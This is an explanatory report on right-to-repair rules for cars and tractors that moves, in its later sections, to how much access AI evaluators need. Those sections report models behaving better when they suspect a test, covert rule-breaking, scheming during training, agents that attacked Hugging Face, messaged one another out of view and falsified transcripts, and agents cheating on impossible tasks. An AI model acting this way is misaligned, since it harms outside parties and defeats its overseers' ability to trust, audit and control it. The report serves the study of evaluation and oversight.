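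Australia's regulator, the ACCC, can act for repairers who cannot afford to sue, but it has been slow to do so. O'Brien asked Subaru for the software in October 2022, and the ACCC filed its case nearly four years later.

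## What repair access did for competition

Lawmakers wrote repair rules largely to help independent repairers compete with dealers, but few researchers have measured the result. One published study compares the number of shops in a state before and after a repair law. No study seems to isolate the effect of a mandate on what drivers pay. Most of the other figures come from groups that want stronger repair laws.

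### The one before-and-after study

Kahane (2022), in *The impact of the Massachusetts 2012 right to repair law*, used census counts of businesses to compare Massachusetts with other states. One of the two methods, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Massachusetts:

effect = (Massachusetts after − Massachusetts before) − (other states after − other states before).

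The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the states alike, such as a recession. For the second method, Kahane built a "synthetic" Massachusetts, a weighted mix of states whose combined figures had closely followed those of the real Massachusetts before the law. Kahane then repeated the procedure for states without such a law to see how often a gap as large as the Massachusetts one appeared by chance. With both methods, Kahane found evidence that the law increased the number of small repair shops and their share of the market.

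One of Kahane's checks weakens this result. The law did not cover firms that repair industrial machinery, so if it caused the growth, car repair in Massachusetts should have grown faster than machinery repair. The estimate was in that direction but was not statistically significant, so repair businesses of all kinds may have been doing well in the state. The census category Kahane used also excludes car dealers, so small shops may have grown relative to larger independents but not to dealers.

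The timing also makes the result hard to interpret. Carmakers extended most of the Massachusetts terms to the whole country in January 2014, so the other states were without them for little more than a year. The study could understate the law's effect, because the comparison states soon got similar benefits. Something else could also have caused the difference.

National figures show no clear shift towards independent repair shops. According to GAO, independent shops' revenue grew by about 43% between 2014 and 2022, while dealers' revenue from repairs and parts grew by 45%. The number of independent shops rose by 4% and the number of dealerships by about 2%. If the 2014 memorandum had brought much new work to independents, their revenue should have grown faster than the dealers'. But access may have kept them from falling behind as cars became more computerised, and national totals cannot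 show what would have happened without it.

### What repairers say they lose

The largest estimate of lost work and time comes from *Closing Shop*, published in November 2026. Wiens and colleagues wrote it for iFixit, which sells repair tools and parts, and two campaign groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and FULU. In their survey of independent mechanics, 88% said that missing or unaffordable software had made them refuse work in the previous year. This figure shows how common the problem was among those surveyed, but not how much work they lost, because a mechanic who refused one car counts the same as one who refused a hundred.

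The report also puts the time that mechanics lose to carmakers' software at $12 billion a year. TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) explains the calculation:

1. About one in five repairs at independent shops needs the carmaker's software.
2. On those jobs, the median estimate from mechanics was 1.25 hours spent buying access, downloading, logging in and waiting.
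3. Across the country this comes to 83 million hours a year, which implies about 66 million such repairs.
4. At a typical shop rate of $140 an hour, those hours are worth about $11.6 billion.

The $12 billion total does not include subscription fees. It depends heavily on the figure of 1.25 hours, which mechanics estimated rather than timed. The total could be too low if a few jobs take far longer than the rest, because it multiplies a median by the number of repairs. It could also be too high, because it counts every hour as lost even though a mechanic can sometimes work on another car during a download. Dealers' technicians also have to log in and wait, so better access would recover only part of the $12 billion.

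How researchers recruit respondents can also skew a survey's results. In March 2026, a shop owner in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described a visit from a campaigner with a PIRG survey and shared the link on a technicians' forum (Ferraina, 2026, *Right to Repair Survey*). This may not have been the survey behind *Closing Shop*, but mechanics annoyed by software are more likely to follow such a link. Ferraina reported few problems overall but rarely took German cars any more because reprogramming them took so long. A shop that stops taking a make for this reason may stop getting requests it would have to refuse.

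Hanvey's figures on cars sent to dealers came from *84% of Independent Repair Shops View Vehicle Data Access as Top Issue* (2024), a survey by the Auto Care Association, which is also an interested party. In that survey, 63% of shops had difficulty with routine repairs daily or weekly. The association's research memo lists common obstacles, including error messages from the car or scan tool (34%), restrictions on tools from other suppliers (33%) and messages telling the user to see a dealer (29%). An error message can have causes other than a carmaker's refusal to share data.

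Aftermarket International reported the survey's estimate that limits on data cost independent shops $3.1 billion a year. That is about $11,000 for each of the 273,000 shops the association counts, compared with about $44,000 per shop for the estimate in *Closing Shop*. The two totals measure different things, since the larger one puts a dollar value on mechanics' time, but a fourfold difference is a good reason to treat both as rough.

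GAO had no stake in the result, but it spoke to only 14 independent repairers and associations. Nine described limits on the data they could get, sometimes for particular makes, although most of the people GAO interviewed thought access was generally adequate. Ten of the 14 said that driver assistance systems could prevent technicians without the necessary equipment or training from doing some repairs. Two dealerships complained about the cost of the same equipment. Independents would therefore still lose some work even if carmakers shared all their data.

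### How fees can defeat a formal right

A shop may have a legal right to a carmaker's software and still be unable to use it profitably. Rivers (2026), in *Fixing A Ford Once Took A Craftsman Set*, gives yearly prices for factory diagnostic software of $3,188 for Tesla, around $2,500 for Ford and about $1,200 for General Motors. Suppose that a small shop services all three makes and clears $150 on each job that needs the software, after wages and parts but before the subscription. A subscription pays for itself only if

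number of jobs × $150 > yearly fee.

The table uses the prices Rivers reports and invented numbers of jobs.

| Make | Yearly fee | Software jobs a year | Fee per job | Jobs needed to cover the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | $2,500 | 50 | $50 | 17 |
| General Motors | $1,200 | 40 | $30 | 8 |
| Tesla | $3,188 | 4 | $797 | 22 |

The shop would subscribe to the Ford and General Motors software and turn away Teslas, even though Tesla was willing to sell to it. A parity rule would not help, because the same yearly fee works out to $1.25 a job for a Ford dealer with 2,000 such jobs a year and $50 a job for the small shop. Each carmaker can also defend its own price as reasonable, but the shop has to pay all of them. Repairers made this point to EPA in 2001, when they objected to its proposed price caps.

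Tools that work with several makes reduce the problem, but they also cost money. Moneywise describes a family shop that paid $4,000 to $5,000 for a universal scan tool, and notes that such tools do not work with every brand.

Shorter subscriptions help more, and many carmakers sell them. Wiens and colleagues want lawmakers to cap software prices at $100 a month or $1,000 a year. If that cap applied to each make, the yearly price would still be too high for the shop with four Tesla jobs, which would pay $250 for each job that brings in $150. The monthly price would work even if the four cars came in different months, because the shop would pay at most $100 a job.

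Paying the fee doesn't always let an owner finish a repair. One owner of a Ford Ranger Raptor replaced a faulty brake module, then bought Ford's software and an adapter to set up the new one. To reset the anti-theft system, the software required professional security credentials that the owner did not have. The new module was already installed, and the truck either would not start or cut out when the owner put it in drive.

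### Dealer prices and the share independents keep

When a mechanic refuses a job, the driver may pay more elsewhere. Wiens and colleagues cite a report by the research firm Lang Marketing, which found that dealers in Massachusetts charged 36% more than independents for the same work. The report dates from 20 October 2020, two weeks before the state voted on the Data Access Law. The Daily Signal's *The End May Be Nigh for Automakers' Monopoly on Car Repair Data*, which supports the REPAIR Act, later repeated the figure as "about 36%" without limiting it to Massachusetts.

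The gap is at best a rough guide to what a driver pays when an independent shop lacks access and the repair moves to a dealer. It does not measure the effect of a repair law, because Massachusetts had had one for eight years by then and dealers still charged more. Dealers may have higher overheads or use more expensive parts, and some customers may prefer them.

For some drivers, losing a local mechanic could also mean paying for a long tow. More than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest Nissan dealer, according to Wiens and colleagues. They also link repair software to the price of car insurance, which has risen by 122% since 2012, compared with 40% for consumer prices overall. More expensive repairs do raise insurers' costs, but insurance also covers injuries, thefts and the value of wrecked cars. The comparison does not show how much of the rise came from software.

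Carmakers reply that the market is already competitive because independents do most repairs once the warranty has expired. Their opponents accept that independents do most of this work, and the Daily Signal article puts the share at 80%. GAO reports that businesses other than dealers received about 70% of spending on cars after their sale each year from 2014 to 2023. That spending includes car washes and products sold in hardware stores, but such a steady share is hard to reconcile with claims that carmakers are driving independents out of business.

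A large overall share can still hide the loss of particular kinds of work. Most independent shops could stay busy with brake pads and tyres while the newest cars went to dealers. Suppose independents do 70 of every 100 repairs, and 14 of those 70 need the carmaker's software, in line with the estimate of one in five. If they lost a tenth of the 14 to dealers, their share would fall only from 70% to 68.6%.

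Dealers have also never serviced every car they sell and do not have enough service bays to do so, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for dealers. Independents would therefore keep a large share of repairs even if their access were poor, and some of the drivers they turned away would have to wait for a dealer.

### The FTC's verdict on manufacturers' reasons

Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine restrictions on repair, and the FTC responded with *Nixing the Fix* (2021). The report drew on a July 2019 workshop, public comments, the agency's own research and a request for empirical studies. It paid particular attention to makers of mobile phones and cars. Manufacturers had defended their restrictions on grounds such as safety, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The FTC found "scant evidence" for these justifications, as quoted in Boondoggle's *Right To Repair, Rising*.

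The finding put the burden of proof on manufacturers, who had made broad claims but produced little data. It did not prove that all the claims were false, and known attacks on cars show that some security objections are valid. It also did not establish how much the restrictions cost consumers.

According to GAO, the FTC highlighted carmakers' efforts to give drivers more choice and credited the 2014 memorandum with helping. The FTC also reported fears that carmakers would use their control of telematics to reduce that choice.

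The agency had already acted on a different restriction in 2015, when it settled charges that BMW had told some owners they would lose their warranty unless dealers did the maintenance and repairs.

### Could a repair right make new cars dearer?

*The Strategic Response to the Right to Repair* (Yang, 2023) explains that repair campaigners expect easier repairs to benefit consumers and the environment. But a manufacturer can respond by changing the price of the product. *Right to Repair* (Jin, Yang and Zhu, 2023) models this response mathematically. In the model, a manufacturer with no rivals sells a product that lasts for a limited time, and a repair law lowers the cost of independent repairs.

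The manufacturer has reasons to move the price in either direction. Cheaper repairs encourage owners to keep an old product, so the manufacturer may cut the price of new ones to persuade them to replace it. Cheaper repairs also make the product worth more to a buyer who thinks ahead. Suppose a buyer expects a 50% chance of needing a $2,000 repair, and a law reduces the bill to $1,400. The expected saving is

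0.5 × ($2,000 − $1,400) = $300.

A manufacturer without rivals could add up to $300 to the price and keep the whole benefit.

*Right to Repair* finds that the price of a new product may first fall and then rise as independent repairs become cheaper. It also finds that, under some conditions, the manufacturer earns less, consumers are worse off and environmental damage increases. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Right-to-Repair Laws* (Yang, Jin and Zhu, 2023), manufacturers may flood the market with cheap goods or raise prices dramatically.

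The model shows that these outcomes are possible, but not that they are likely for cars. A carmaker that added $300 to its price would risk losing buyers to a rival whose repairs had also become cheaper. People who already own a car gain from cheaper repairs without paying the higher price. The prediction could be tested by comparing new-car prices before and after a repair mandate, but nobody seems to have done so.

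### Access to tractor software through antitrust law

In July 2026 the tractor maker Deere agreed to open its repair software to farmers and independent repairers, although no federal repair law covered it. The FTC had sued Deere in January 2025, and five states joined the case. They relied mainly on the Sherman Act, the federal law against monopolies. The complaint alleged that Deere gave its full diagnostic program, Service ADVISOR, only to dealers and offered everyone else a weaker version that could not reprogram a machine's computers. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

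Deere argued that it could not monopolise repairs because its dealers carried them out. Judge Iain Johnston rejected this in June 2025. He held that the test was the power to control prices or exclude competitors, which Deere could have because it decided who got the software. He also accepted that repairs to one brand could form a separate market if buyers cannot work out what a machine will cost over its lifetime. The earlier example of a $300 price rise assumed instead that the buyer can foresee the cost of repairs.

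These rulings decided whether the case could proceed, and the parties settled before a trial could test the evidence. Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets out the terms and would last ten years. Deere must offer owners and independent repairers the same repair tools and information as its dealers, including those needed to reprogram components and to restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. It must also tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

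Prices must be "fair and reasonable", judged by seven factors that include what farmers and repairers can afford and closely resemble EPA's 2003 list. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) explains that the FTC wanted to stop Deere from nominally offering tools at prices too high for buyers to afford. The law firm Freshfields sees the lack of a fixed price rule as the main open question.

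Future tools are another weak point. Deere has to share a new tool only after more than half of its US dealer locations have it. Ferguson reasons that a tool so widely used is no longer experimental, but Deere could keep a useful tool below that threshold for years. The order also leaves out information that Deere never distributes outside the company, a limit similar to the one that let carmakers withhold telematics data. For some engines, Deere must try to get an outside supplier's approval before sharing certain functions.

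Deere's reporting duties are stricter than those in the carmakers' 2014 memorandum. Deere must report every 60 days until it has released all the promised functions, then once a year. The reports must contain evidence and list complaints about access or retaliation. If Deere breaks the order, the FTC and the states can ask the court to extend it or hold the company in contempt.

Farmers won a $99 million settlement fund in a separate class action, which Johnston preliminarily approved in May 2026. The government's settlement pays farmers nothing, but 404 Media considers its repair terms far better than those in the class action settlement.

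The order takes legal effect only when the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere promised to comply in the meantime and has until 31 December 2026 to release the remaining functions, so it is too early to look for an effect on repair prices.

The same approach would be harder to use against most carmakers. Deere allegedly refused to sell its full software to independents, whereas carmakers generally sell theirs. A government that sued a carmaker would have to show that the software's price or missing functions shut out competitors, and a victory would bind only that company.

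## How much access an AI evaluation needs

Unlike a mechanic, who soon notices that the car still does not work, an AI evaluator may never learn that they had too little access, because a test that misses a danger gives the same result as a test of a safe model. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the effect of access in experiments where they already know the right answer.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an "auditing game" that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. The organisers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to ordinary API access failed. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and only one team lacked both, so the game cannot show which made the difference or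 how much of either would have been enough.

### An experiment with three resources

Goyal and colleagues separately varied access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power. They used a probe in place of a human auditor. The probe was a small neural network that they trained on examples with known answers and tested on new ones. They measured computing power by the probe's size, which ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters.

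At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the score behind the answer. Further levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, which lie between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times because chance affects how well a small network learns.

They began with fairness. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse, and its fairness gap is

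gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

The probe had to estimate this gap for classifiers it had never seen, using 4 to 100 queries each. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

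Simple statistics explain why queries matter so much here. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 0.20. An auditor who compares *m* people from each group has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of

√(0.6 × 0.4/m + 0.4 × 0.6/m).

With two people from each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.49, more than twice the gap itself. With 50 from each, it is about 0.10. The model's answers already contain what the auditor needs, so looking inside the model adds little.

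The second task was to catch a developer who falsifies answers. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to another. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and chose each substitute case so that the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

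A probe given only the final answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, including the score behind each answer raised the probe's score by 0.08, and including the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained traces of the real input that later layers had lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

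These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the researchers picked the nearest case with the opposite answer. The model's scores for such cases were close to zero, meaning it barely favored either answer, and this exposed the fraud almost every time. An auditor who expects cheating this crude would therefore ask for too little access to detect a more careful attempt.

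### Lies told by language models

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The researchers told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked it whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is a city. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify the reply as truthful or a lie. The researchers trained it on 100 to 3,000 transcripts of such exchanges.

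The hidden layer nearest the output made the largest difference, raising the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Probes averaged 0.92 with that one layer and 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

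The probe used only 256 numbers, produced by averaging the layer's activations over the reply and compressing the result. Most of the benefit of white-box access in this task therefore came from a small part of the access that the term covers.

Full access also helped more on Mistral than on Gemma. With 3,000 transcripts and the reply text alone, a small probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. A rule that gave evaluators just enough access for Gemma would give them too little for Mistral.

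### How one resource can replace another

A contour line on a map joins places of equal height. A level curve does the same for audits, joining the combinations of resources that give the same quality. If P(a, n) is the quality of an audit with access *a* and *n* transcripts, the level curve for quality *c* contains every combination for which

P(a, n) = c.

The table gives the average results for Mistral with the largest probe. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

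| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 180 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Word probabilities | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| One hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| All six layers tested | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Suppose an auditor needs a score of 0.88. One hidden layer with 180 transcripts gives 0.884, and word probabilities with 3,000 transcripts, about 17 times as many, give 0.883. If the developer refuses to reveal the layer, an auditor with word probabilities could ask for more transcripts and do about as well. The reply text alone does not reach 0.88 within the range tested.

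With Qwen, however, no amount of data in the experiment made up for lacking access to a hidden layer. Word probabilities with 3,000 transcripts again gave a score of 0.884, while one hidden layer gave 0.983 with only 100 transcripts. On average across the four models, more data did not fully make up for less access.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could use such curves to negotiate. But drawing a curve requires every level of access and a set of correct answers. An auditor facing a new model has neither, and cannot tell beforehand whether the model will behave like Mistral or like Qwen. Researchers would have to draw the curves for models they can fully inspect and hope the results apply to others. The curves also show only what these probes achieved, and a better method might need less access.

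### Whether more access is always better

The researchers then tested the lie detectors on three kinds of lies they had not been trained on. The model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose, picked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question on a dangerous topic, or described its own character falsely. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

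For the multiple-choice lies, the detectors did best with word probabilities and worse when they used hidden layers. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. For probes that used hidden layers, extra transcripts also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028, although the effect varied by model and type of lie. The probes probably overfit by learning details peculiar to the lies in their training data, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. More information would have given them more such details to learn.

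It is better to allow evaluators more access, because they can ignore what they don't need. But using the extra access can make a particular test worse while making it look more thorough. To know what to ignore, an evaluator needs known examples of the kind of lie in question, and these are hardest to get for the deception that worries evaluators most, the kind nobody has seen yet.

Access is also less useful when evaluators lack the time to use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a developer allows only a short evaluation, handing over more documents helps little, because nobody will be able to work through them.

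### What evaluators would see at each level

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, topics included in or excluded from training, details of safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 |
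| AL2 | Log-probabilities, ordinary fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, the settings used in the product | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients (which show how a small internal change would alter the result), fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 |

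They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. Even AL1 gives much more access than an ordinary customer gets. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today.

The paper also argues that one kind of access does not seem to substitute for another. Its example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Backdoors are very hard to find from outside, even with all the training data. The Mistral result shows that the claim is too strong as a general rule, and the paper accepts that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation. But the claim is right about faults that leave almost no trace in the answers an evaluator is likely to collect, since a thousand more such answers would not reveal them.

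Brundage and colleagues ask instead how far the public can rely on an auditor's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as the model and differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, chains of thought, scores for possible next words, a few internal documents, key staff | Abilities that need skilled testing to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
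| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, some training data, records of computing use, safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
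| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights and training data, tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, sites inspected at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no sign of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that repeating the company's own tests gave the same results, and that the tested model was the one customers use. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though these figures are very uncertain. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but said they might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

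The two schemes divide access differently. AAL-1 includes the scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. Neither scheme is based on measurements like those of Goyal and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues drew theirs from published research, expert discussions and the wording of an EU code. Using a single level for every audit would also fit the experimental results poorly, because a fairness audit gained almost nothing from access to hidden layers, while auditors could not detect falsified answers from the final answers alone.

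### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume this problem affects every black-box result.

Its best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and watched what it did next. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions (rule-breaking that the model hides) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the edits changed the model's behaviour, the result is more than a correlation, but it covers only one model.

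Apollo Research lists four newer models that wrote in their reasoning, while being evaluated, that they might be in a test: Meta's Muse Spark, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This does not show that the suspicion made them behave better. But if a model suspects a test in nearly every run, evaluators have few runs in which it does not.

A calculation with invented rates shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, the evaluator will observe a rate of

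0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%.

If the model seldom has this suspicion in ordinary use, its rate of misbehaviour there will be close to 20%. Running the same test more often would only measure the misleading 5.75% more precisely. The evaluator could look only at runs in which the model did not have this suspicion, but 1,000 runs would include only about 50 of these, with about ten cases of misbehaviour.

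Sorting the runs this way also requires the model to write down its suspicion, which evaluators cannot count on. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that an AI agent is usually monitored by another agent, which reviews its actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

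### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. This list runs from AL1 to AL3 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Apollo includes activations because, it argues, safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing it, and developers would find it harder to train away the internal signs than the written ones. In one Anthropic analysis, a tool that puts activations into words found signs of test awareness 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned being tested.

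Apollo also asks for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic used steering on two of its models to suppress internal patterns linked to test awareness, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased. Under Apollo's proposed parity rule, a developer that uses steering in its own tests would have to give outside evaluators equivalent tools, unless it could show that the evaluators did not need them or had an equally good alternative.

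In the lie-detection experiment, detectors that were almost perfect on familiar lies often failed on new ones, which is a reason for caution about Apollo's hope that activations will reveal deceptive goals. Steering is less exposed to this problem because the evaluator observes the model's behaviour instead of relying on a detector. But the evaluator must still find the right internal pattern, and suppressing it could disturb other behaviour. The case for white-box access is therefore stronger for experiments that change a model's beliefs about its situation than for a general lie detector.

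### Examining the training run

Even full access to the finished model may come too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a schemer can escape detection in the finished model only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do in other situations. A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not halfway through, when it still wrote its intentions down. Evaluators should therefore examine the training as well as the finished model.

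Apollo proposes to build up access in three steps:

1. In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them, or let them use the checkpoints through an API and follow up on what they find.
2. In data inspections, they examine the examples, tasks and rewards used in training. This can show whether training rewarded the model for scheming, which a test written by an outsider cannot establish.
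3. In process reviews, the developer records what went wrong during training and how it responded. A developer that sees alarming reasoning might train the model on more pleasant examples. Done often enough, this could teach the model to hide its reasoning, even if each correction was sensible.

These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody yet knows which patterns of correction are harmful. It also plans to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

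Some evidence shows that checkpoints can differ greatly. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an Apollo study of checkpoints from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with whatever would grade its work, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This increase during training supports testing several checkpoints, but it doesn't support Apollo's more worrying suggestion that such a tendency could appear and then stop being visible, since here it was strongest near the end.

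Outsiders have had little chance to look for the pattern Apollo fears. In August 2026, three independent researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

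## Voluntary access: evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

OpenAI could exclude training from the August 2026 investigation because most outside evaluation of frontier AI depends on the developer's consent. Even so, evaluators' access grew during 2026 from short tests through an API to work inside the companies' offices.

### Testing agreements with governments

In August 2024 the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release under arrangements with their developers. Government institutes, like private evaluators, depend on the developer's timetable.

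The UK institute, for example, could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards before OpenAI released the model. A developer can keep adjusting safeguards until launch, so test results for one version may not apply to the next. Unlike EPA, which can hold back an uncertified car, the institute had no power to delay the release until it finished the check.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills found a way to send one another messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then brought in two employees of METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another independent research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their work in unusual detail. On 29 July the two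 sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How far did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

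The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed a day earlier for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could shift some of the blame from its models to the test. The question was still reasonable, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and METR found that this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also set the period under review, which ended on 13 July, although agents continued to compromise the company's own systems after that date. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents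 did, but no independent judgement of whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers more access as the work went on. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit, it ran a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board and gave them the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. In total, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw chains of thought.

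They also tested whether the collection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If agents missing from the collection had written 5% of the messages, about five of the 100 should have had no match. METR concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the messages. Evaluators can seldom check a developer's data this way. METR could because the message board provided a second record, though that record also came from OpenAI.

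Even a complete set of transcripts was not fully reliable, because the agents had learned to falsify them. In about 7%, an agent had disguised which command it had run. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments with this method by the agents, but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the list, and the table compares that list with the access METR had in August.

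| What METR said investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but no queries to the model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
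| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| For a more thorough study, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

The lack of access to the main model matters most for explaining the attack. The researchers could read the agents' reasoning, but could not change the instructions and see whether the model behaved differently. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it means that a rule giving evaluators the same access as OpenAI's staff would not have given METR the model.

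Practical terms mattered as much as formal ones. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. OpenAI first limited the agents to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million. Keeping the lower limit could have slowed the analysis roughly tenfold without OpenAI refusing anything. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days. That amount is within Brundage and colleagues' estimated cost range for an entire limited audit, so an evaluator without free credits could hardly have done this work.

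The AI agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes, including one that omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

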